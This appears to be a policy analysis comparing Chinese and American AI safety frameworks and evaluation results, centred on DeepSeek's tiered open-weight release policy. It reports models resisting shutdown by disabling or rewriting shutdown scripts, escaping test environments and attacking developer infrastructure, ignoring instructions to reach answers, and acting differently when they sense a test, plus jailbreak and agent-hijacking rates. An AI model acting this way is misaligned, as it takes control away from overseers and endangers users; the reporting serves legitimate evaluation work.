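In early frameworks, companies promised to stop if a model came close to a dangerous level of ability and they lacked adequate protections, whatever their rivals did. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges of this kind. Some now make their response depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026.

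The index's reviewers criticized this as a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the board. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, Russell said that companies used to promise to release a system only with protections suited to its abilities, but now plan to release it even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

Anthropic and OpenAI now say that a slowdown or pause in frontier work should be possible, and the head of Google DeepMind would back a pause too. According to the Future of Life Institute, each of these positions is conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Nobody has promised to go first, and the statements include no criteria for starting or ending a pause.

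This gives some support to one argument against Chinese exports, that careless competitors push careful companies to take less care. American companies have said this in their own policies. But they also compete fiercely with one another, and a framework that weakens when a rival is careless would also weaken if that rival were an American company such as xAI. The index does not show that Chinese competition in particular caused any of the four to retreat.

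### Chinese commitments before DeepSeek's policy

Chinese companies had made safety promises well before December 2026, though mostly collective and general ones. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry association. They promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and can't do, and set up internal structures for safety. The Carnegie Endowment saw enough agreement between these commitments and the ones from Seoul to call it a consensus, which it thought might become an informal path to international rules.

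That reading now looks optimistic about what the signatures would achieve. Eighteen months later, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had published a framework. A promise to test for severe threats also doesn't commit a company to any particular response if it finds one, and the response is the part of a framework that costs money.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a more detailed Chinese template. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, and they have since issued version 2.0. The first version, from July 2025, divides models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models as usual and keep monitoring them. Yellow-zone models need stronger protections and tighter control over who uses them. Red-zone models have crossed a line that the framework treats as intolerable,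 and developers should suspend their development or release.

The laboratory has also used the framework to assess the frontier risks of current models, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report that had reached version 1.5 by February. So some researchers in China do work on catastrophic risk. But adopting the framework is voluntary for developers, just as adopting a template from METR would be for an American company.

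Some Chinese developers do safety work without a framework. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with building some safety research into its products and making some preparations for incidents and for threats from its own internal use of AI. Alibaba has safety staff in both its Qwen model team and its company security team, and it discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. But the institute's reviewers said it was "complete passivity" for a developer of very advanced AI to leave safety to the government, and they rejected that approach.

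DeepSeek had the weakest record of the three. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, criticised the company over safety testing for V3.2, a model from late 2025. The article said V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that some later open-weight model will be, and that testing has to reveal this before release because nobody can take the weights back afterwards. It gave the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that was found after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributor eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

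### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek's new policy directly addresses that objection. A 12-page public summary of the internal policy covers four systemic risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The fullest press account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, by the Chinese technology journalist 程 (2026).

DeepSeek defines loss of control broadly, as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, according to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, a report in the Beijing News. The definition includes self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Anthropic and OpenAI write about much the same risks, none of which involve political content.

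For each risk, the evaluators have to answer three questions in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people isn't necessarily inclined to, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* for the business news outlet Yicai.

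DeepSeek's policy treats a hosted service and an open-weight release as separate decisions. DeepSeek may approve a model for its own website and API but still refuse to publish the weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Before publishing any weights, it has to test the model without its system-level safeguards. This is sensible because tests of the hosted version would be a poor guide to how a copy running in Jakarta or Nairobi behaves.

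DeepSeek's next step depends on how the model compares with other companies' models, specifically the strongest open-weight model, which anyone can download, and the leading closed models, which people can use only through a service. DeepSeek assigns a separate tier in each of the four risk areas and ignores overall rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that is mediocre at most things could therefore face strict conditions if it is very good at hacking.

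- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek can offer it as a service and publish the weights once it passes the ordinary safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must compare it with a set of red lines, apply protections (preferably ones that still work after release), complete the tests without safeguards and consider releasing it in stages. An ethics committee must also approve the release.
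- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and the company records it internally.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It can pause, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

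The AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to 刘. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release, which helps prevent staff from evaluating their own work. But the committee's members are company insiders, and some work on the products whose release they would have to block. OpenAI's arrangement has a similar weakness, because its leaders can overrule their safety advisers.

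DeepSeek now has a safety framework by the definition used in this comparison. The policy specifies the severe risks, when a result would stop a release and who decides. It is vaguest about the results. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, sets no fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin. An outsider could learn that a margin existed without learning its size. Anthropic's thresholds are also qualitative, so the two companies differ less on this point than their index grades would suggest.

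The measures for models already in circulation are necessarily weak. DeepSeek will monitor public reports and research about them and take complaints through a contact channel. 程 reports that it also counts its licence and acceptable-use terms as protections. But DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use, and criminals would ignore such restrictions anyway.

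### When a rival's release changes the tier

Because DeepSeek defines its tiers by comparison with other companies' models, the thresholds rise whenever a rival releases something stronger. Suppose a test of cyberattack ability gives scores from 0 to 100, and DeepSeek has two unreleased models. Model A scores 60 and Model B scores 85. (The real policy uses expert judgement and not a single score, but the logic is the same.)

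| Situation | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier of Model A (60) | Tier of Model B (85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 80 | L2 | L3 |
| A rival publishes the weights of a stronger model | 65 | 80 | L1 | L3 |
| Another rival then launches a stronger closed model | 65 | 90 | L1 | L2 |

Although neither of DeepSeek's models has changed, Model A no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, and Model B has moved from a tier that normally rules out open weights to one that allows them under certain conditions.

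A reasonable argument for the first of these changes is that a release should be judged by the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. An attacker who can already download a model that scores 65, for example, gains little from one that scores 60.

The argument works less well when releasing the model that set the bar was a mistake. If a careless developer publishes weights that give real help with biological weapons, DeepSeek's next model could be almost as dangerous and still count as L1. It might also be smaller or cheaper to run, and so reach people who could never have used the first one. Several developers with the same rule could also release models in turn, each slightly more dangerous than the last, until the total added risk was large. DeepSeek seems to have thought of this last problem, because its risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk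 as well as its marginal one, according to 程. The red lines are also a fixed limit in principle, but an L1 model doesn't have to go through the red-line analysis.

The argument is weakest for Model B. A rival's closed model stays on its owner's servers, so its launch doesn't make comparable weights available to anyone else. DeepSeek can therefore infer almost nothing from the launch about whether publishing Model B has become safer, but the launch still lowers Model B's tier.

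Open models have usually trailed the best closed ones by some months, so most of DeepSeek's releases will probably fall into L1 or L2. This is awkward for the policy debate in Washington, because if American companies lengthen their lead, fewer DeepSeek models will reach L3 and DeepSeek's own rules will hold back fewer weights. American policies with exceptions for careless competitors have a similar flaw, since they also let a competitor's behaviour lower the standard.

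### MiniMax and other Chinese developers

On the same day that DeepSeek published its policy, the Shanghai start-up MiniMax launched M4, which it describes as the most intelligent model it has trained. MiniMax offers M4 as a hosted service but has held back the weights. According to *MiniMax M4*, a listing in the software directory TrustList, the company says it will publish them after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks.

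MiniMax was cautious because of what M4 did in testing. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks and found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. It also combined vulnerabilities to escape from its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, which led the company to strengthen its defences. MiniMax reduced some of M4's abilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a limited group of approved research institutions in China.

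Customers abroad will therefore get a version of M4 that should be less useful to hackers, but hospitals and banks outside China won't have the full model to check their own software. The protection this gives will depend on whether people who obtain the weights can restore the missing abilities with further training.

Ma also mentions that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new restrictions to curb misuse, but doesn't say which models they cover or what they forbid, so they can't be compared with a framework. The timing suggests a shift beyond any one company. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) wrote in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the Chinese government was moving towards free release of basic models, security reviews for frontier ones and domestic use only for the most sensitive. DeepSeek's tiers and MiniMax's restricted edition both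 fit that pattern, so the companies may be preparing for rules they expect.

### Has any framework changed a release?

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the clearest American case of a developer limiting a model because of what it could do. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute cites it as an example of systems whose capabilities companies judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026. The US Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days, but that was a government decision and isn't evidence about the company's framework. Even the restriction of Mythos is only suggestive evidence that frameworks change what developers do, because a company without one might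 have done the same for fear of lawsuits or customers' reactions.

American companies have also slowed their own work. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards, according to 刘. Both are among the four companies that had earlier weakened their pledges to pause unilaterally, yet they delayed work without waiting for a global agreement. A company that weakens its written pledge doesn't always act less cautiously, but outsiders have less to hold it to in the future.

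M4 is the best Chinese example, and in one respect it is stronger than the American ones, because MiniMax delayed an irreversible step, the release of the model's weights. But the decision covered only one model. We can't infer from it what MiniMax would do with M5, or what test result would have kept M4's weights private permanently. If MiniMax releases the weights within weeks as planned, we will learn more about its standards from the third-party evaluation than we have from the delay.

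DeepSeek has so far changed its testing more visibly than its releases. It commissioned an outside evaluation of one of its models, which appeared in late November as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. Those are good terms for a paid evaluation, though Concordia AI has a connection to DeepSeek's policy, which uses red-line categories from a framework Concordia AI co-wrote. The assessment came out before DeepSeek published the new policy, so it can't show that the policy works.

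DeepSeek's next release will be a better test of its policy. The company has promised to publish a model card, a public description of a model and its limits, with every general-purpose model. According to 程, DeepSeek must confirm in each card that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risks it covered, summarise the results (including any from outsiders) and give its reasons for the release. Readers would at least learn which risks DeepSeek tested and why it thought the release was safe, and if it publishes new weights without this information, anyone will be able to see that it has broken its own policy.

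## Do Chinese models do worse in safety tests?

Chinese models usually do worse in safety tests. Most testers who have compared them with American models have found it easier to get dangerous help from the Chinese ones, and the newest Chinese models still attempt practical hacking tasks without refusing. But CAISI's most detailed comparison tested the American models with a provider's filters and the Chinese models without them. At least one Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, is much harder to hijack than DeepSeek's models were in 2025. In hacking ability, the best Chinese models are months behind the best closed American ones.

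Evaluators run two kinds of test that people often confuse in public debate. Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best, so evaluators try to keep refusals from affecting the results. Safeguard tests measure whether the model will do something dangerous when asked. A weak model that refuses nothing may be less dangerous than a strong one that refuses most requests.

### DeepSeek in 2025

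The jailbreak result that Anthropic and Fedasiuk both cite, 94% compliance against 8% for American models, comes from an evaluation that CAISI published on 30 September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1-0528 had the 94% rate, and CAISI considered it the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the other two presumably did no better.

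In the evaluation's agent hijacking tests, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details, all in a simulated environment. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because it could mean 12% compared with 1%, or 96% compared with 8%.

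A jailbreak helps a user who wants to do damage, but a hijacked agent works against a user who has done nothing wrong. Hijacking is therefore probably the more pressing problem for a bank or ministry choosing a model. Before testing Chinese models this way, CAISI used simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich to test agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

CAISI has not tested safeguards every time. Its November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability, censorship and adoption but not safeguards, and its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. This may be one reason people were still citing the 94% figure long after DeepSeek had replaced the model it described.

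The May report shows how CAISI calculates the gap between countries in months. CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each benchmark task a difficulty δ, and takes the model's chance of success to be 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It finds the values that best fit all the results, then looks for the date when American models had the same ability as the model being tested. By this method, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier. V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which means that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro seemed only about two months behind.

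That same month, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested V4 Pro's safeguards for FAR.AI, an American research group. Their paper, *Security Stress Test*, reports that the model refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. When the researchers tried to get round its safeguards, they succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, and the model's answers lost almost none of their usual quality.

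Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API, so self-hosting can't explain the result. Any filters DeepSeek ran on its own service made almost no difference. The study shows that V4 Pro's safeguards were weak in May 2026, but not how they compared with those of American models, because the published results don't include any.

### GLM-5.2: a mixed result

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's safeguards with those of GPT-5.5, three of Anthropic's Opus models and other Chinese open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

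For the hijacking test, CAISI gave each model a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and planted an attacker's instructions in them. It tried 31 publicly available attacks and used the most effective one for each model and each of four malicious tasks. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

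The second hijacking test is more informative because a developer can train a model to ignore attacks that are already public. But it is much smaller, covering one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions, with five runs for each model. This is likely why CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open models.

GLM-5.2 also did well on overtly malicious questions about hacking. CAISI wrote 30 such requests and tried them first on their own, then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both times. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so the answers it did give might not have been useful.

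GLM-5.2 did much worse when the task was to build an attack. ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to write the most powerful exploit it can (an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw). CAISI gave the models ten of these tasks and counted how many messages each completed, out of a maximum of 300, before it began to refuse, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

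GLM-5.2 refuses requests that state a harmful purpose, but it will do the same dangerous work when no such purpose is stated. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker has no reason to state one. But security teams also write exploits to find out whether a flaw in their systems matters, and a model that refuses all such work can't help them do this.

CAISI's comparison favours the American models most clearly in biology. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models, but many more than the American ones, and in greater detail. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were right, so a confident but wrong answer would have counted against GLM-5.2 as much as a correct one.

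### Kimi K3: no effective refusals, but less skill

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026. A week later, before the weights were due to be released, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It found that K3's safeguards didn't stop the model from trying to develop exploits or attack simulated networks.

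This finding is often paired with the scores of American models, which the evaluators tested with system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the scores don't show how the models' safeguards compare.

K3 was far behind the best American models in cyberattack ability. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the best American models, which the evaluators didn't name, averaged 76.2%. The most severe outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved it in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in an average of 20.

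The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

One success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate how often K3 would succeed in general, but it shows that K3 can succeed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. However, the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

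In the same month, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. It estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the evaluators. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but it didn't keep refusing.

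K3 also broke out of a British government environment for cyber tests, according to the US security company Frontier Security, which blamed insufficient controls. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) adds that similar incidents had involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so the escape is poor evidence of a specifically Chinese problem.

### GLM-5.3 catches up on exploits

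The July findings were partly reassuring because Chinese models with weak safeguards were also much worse at hacking, but that soon went out of date. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and on 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never succeeded against Claude models with their usual safeguards. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders.

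Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued publicly for tighter controls on Chinese AI, so these results need support from other sources. Japan's AI Safety Institute has provided it for the ability to write exploits. The institute ran all 41 ExploitBench tasks and found that GLM-5.3 reached the most severe level in eight, compared with one for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on the tests, stresses that the institute ran the submitted code to check that it worked.

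The institute also warned against reading too much into the result. It tested V8 alone, without the other barriers that protect a real browser. The flaws were already public, so GLM-5.3 may have been trained on solutions to some of them.

Irregular, an AI security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026).

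In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it had memorised. The model repeatedly output such code anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Pogorelec writes that Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, but in tests that didn't forbid it. The GLM-5.3 result matters to ordinary customers because an agent that ignores one instruction in order to finish a task may ignore others.

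### Two Chinese groups test DeepSeek

Most of the evidence so far comes from American and British testers. In the autumn, two organisations in Beijing published tests of DeepSeek models, focusing more on whether people could keep control of them.

Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one about blackmail. But after a warning that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

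The model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory during a long task, despite instructions not to interfere with it. According to Reuters, this was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release, so the behaviour is relevant to many more people than it would be in a research prototype.

Concordia AI's November assessment covered DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, the August version of the model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment on terms that gave Concordia AI control of the findings. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the April version of V4 Pro.

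V4 Pro 0813 had weaker dangerous abilities than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. It can help people find and exploit software flaws, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and may help with laboratory problems. It was much safer than the April version.

Concordia AI also ran many of its tests both with and without the kind of extra guardrails a provider might add. V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without the guardrails and 12% with them. When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

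In the shutdown test, Concordia AI noticed that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in real use. The closeness of Fangcun's 39% to Concordia AI's 40% may be a coincidence, because the two groups tested different models with different methods.

Both groups found that the problem shrinks when the operator takes simple precautions. A hospital that hosts V4 Pro wants its shutdown command to work, so it has good reason to add the instruction or guardrail. Misuse is different because a criminal who hosts the same model will add neither.

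### Filters on one side of the comparison

CAISI's July comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models is hard to interpret because CAISI tested the models under different conditions. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without system-level safeguards, but it reached the American models through cloud services, with the filters that ordinary customers get. CAISI discloses this and warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own API might give different results.

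Comparing an unfiltered Chinese model with a filtered American one is reasonable if the question is what a person can do with each product. Someone who self-hosts GLM-5.2 gets no filters, and a Claude subscriber can't remove them. The comparison doesn't reliably show which company trained its model to behave better, because some of the American model's refusals may come from a separate filter.

The size of this effect is unknown for GLM-5.2, but Concordia AI's results suggest that it could be large. Guardrails cut one DeepSeek model's rate of shutdown resistance by more than two-thirds and restored much of the safety lost to jailbreaks. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models might narrow if both had filters, or if neither did. But the effect may also be small, since DeepSeek's hosted service did almost nothing to stop determined users in FAR.AI's test in May.

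### Evaluators with something at stake

All of the main testers have a stake in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published its 2025 results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", as NIST reported. In the same evaluation, CAISI tested how often models repeated Communist Party narratives.

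CAISI has nevertheless published results that don't suit that message. It found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models, and that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. These results make its unfavourable findings more credible, but politicians still influence which models CAISI tests and which results they publicise.

Chinese testers face different pressures. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, and a company that wants more such work has a reason not to embarrass its clients, even when the fee doesn't depend on the result. Another Chinese developer, Tencent, used Fangcun and a second firm, Alice, to test its Hy4 model before release, Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. Still, a tester hoping to flatter DeepSeek would have been unlikely to publish the 40% figure.

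American, British and Chinese evaluators all found that determined users could get DeepSeek or Z.ai models to help with things they should refuse, or that safeguards barely slowed an attack. These evaluators have different interests, so bias is less likely to explain their agreement. There is much less agreement about how Chinese models compare with American ones, because few testers outside the US government and Anthropic published a direct comparison of safeguards.

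### The same model with different scores

Even a capability test with no political content can give unstable results. CAISI's report of 8 July gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published about two weeks later, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24%, well outside that margin. CAISI doesn't explain the difference, which a small change in the test setup could easily have caused.

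The discrepancy was much larger at Japan's institute, where GLM-5.3 first scored 0.61 points out of 16, which suggested it was far worse than GLM-5.2. Staff checked the logs and saw that in 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades its code. They changed three settings that control how the model receives its own earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34, according to 日本時事新聞. The table converts all the scores to percentages.

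| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 8 July | 21.4% | – | 38.1% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July | 24% | – | – |
| Japan's institute, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Japan's institute, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | – |
| CAISI, September | – | about 61% | – |

CAISI's September figure is the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one, so part of the gap between their scores for GLM-5.3 may come from the extra tries. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is also uneven, because the institute revised the settings only for the Chinese models. A ministry that read only the institute's first result would have thought GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless.

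Errors of this kind usually make a model look weaker than it is, because an evaluator can fail to bring out an ability the model has but can hardly get working exploits from a model that can't write them. Low capability scores for a newly released open-weight model therefore deserve more doubt than high ones, especially since attackers can keep adjusting the settings indefinitely.

Safety results for one version of a model can't be applied to another without a new test. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May, Concordia AI tested the August version, and Fangcun tested a smaller model from October. Old results still matter after a company releases a better model, because anyone with a copy of R1-0528 can still run it, with the same weaknesses that CAISI found in 2025.

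### Is the gap narrowing?

The answer depends on the kind of safety tested. Chinese models have improved most at resisting hijacking. In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow an attacker's instructions. In July 2026, no public attack worked on GLM-5.2. Against new attacks, it ranked between other open-weight models and closed American ones. Because the tests and developers differ, these results don't measure DeepSeek's progress, but they show that a Chinese open-weight model can resist hijacking well.

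The evidence on whether Chinese models refuse harmful requests is mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests even under public jailbreaks, a far better result than R1-0528's 94% compliance. A few months later, however, Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time. The attacks differed, so GLM-5.3 may be no worse than GLM-5.2, which resisted well-known jailbreaks but might have failed against others. The evidence suggests that leading Chinese models now usually refuse blunt harmful requests, but that many can still be jailbroken.

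Chinese models show little sign of having started to refuse practical hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse them in July, nor did GLM-5.3 in October. In December, UK AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had published in November, and recorded no refusals. On biology, GLM-5.2 did better than other Chinese models but was well behind the American ones, and no later test has repeated that comparison.

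Meanwhile, the models have become much more capable. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI thinks the gap of four to seven months has broadly held. Chinese developers are keeping pace with a fast-moving frontier without adding safeguards at the same rate.

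American politicians have described the gap more dramatically. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote on 20 November that Chinese models no longer remain "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. That is compatible with UK AISI's July estimate, which already included gaps of less than six months. The House report's own example is also of a lag, since the Chinese model matched an American one from five months earlier.

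### Weak safeguards and lower capability

Weak safeguards matter only to the extent that a model can do something dangerous. Kimi K3 had almost no effective safeguards against hacking in July, but it never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, so an attacker who needed that result gained little from the weak safeguards.

In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution in 7 of 41 tasks (17%), compared with an average of 20 of 41 (49%) for the best American models in July with their filters off. If an attacker can always get GLM-5.3 to try but has to get past filters to use an American model, these figures imply that the American model is more useful only if the attacker gets past its filters more than about 35% of the time. Anthropic reports that its attacks on safeguarded Claude models never worked. The calculation is rough because it combines results from different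 testers and settings, but it shows how a weaker model can be more dangerous.

Chinese models can also make attacks cheaper. AISI estimated in July that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek has since raised its prices, but even at several times the July price, an attacker could run V4 Pro many times for the cost of one attempt with Opus. An attack that usually fails may still be worthwhile if it costs a few dollars and the attacker has thousands of possible targets.

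Criminals also don't need the best model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. This case doesn't show that the attacker would have failed without DeepSeek or with an American open-weight model, but it makes it hard to argue that a model is harmless just because it is some months behind.

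Models that refuse too much also cause problems. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems that involved OpenAI's models, because the guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests. GLM-5.2's compliance helped the victim of an attack here, though it can also help criminals. A safeguard test would have counted the American refusals as successes, and none of the main evaluations measures how often a model refuses to help victims of attacks.

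## Is the difference due to the country or to open weights?

The country and the open weights both matter, but they affect different safeguards. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor, patch or recall the copies, whether the model is American or Chinese. How well a model resists jailbreaks seems to depend more on which company trained it. In the closest like-for-like comparison, from 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss appears to have resisted them far better than DeepSeek's R1-0528. There is very little newer evidence on Western open-weight models.

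### What a download leaves behind

Besides filtering and monitoring requests, a company that hosts a model can correct its mistakes. For example, it may be able to block a new jailbreak for every customer within days. Britain's AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can share copies and run them on private systems.

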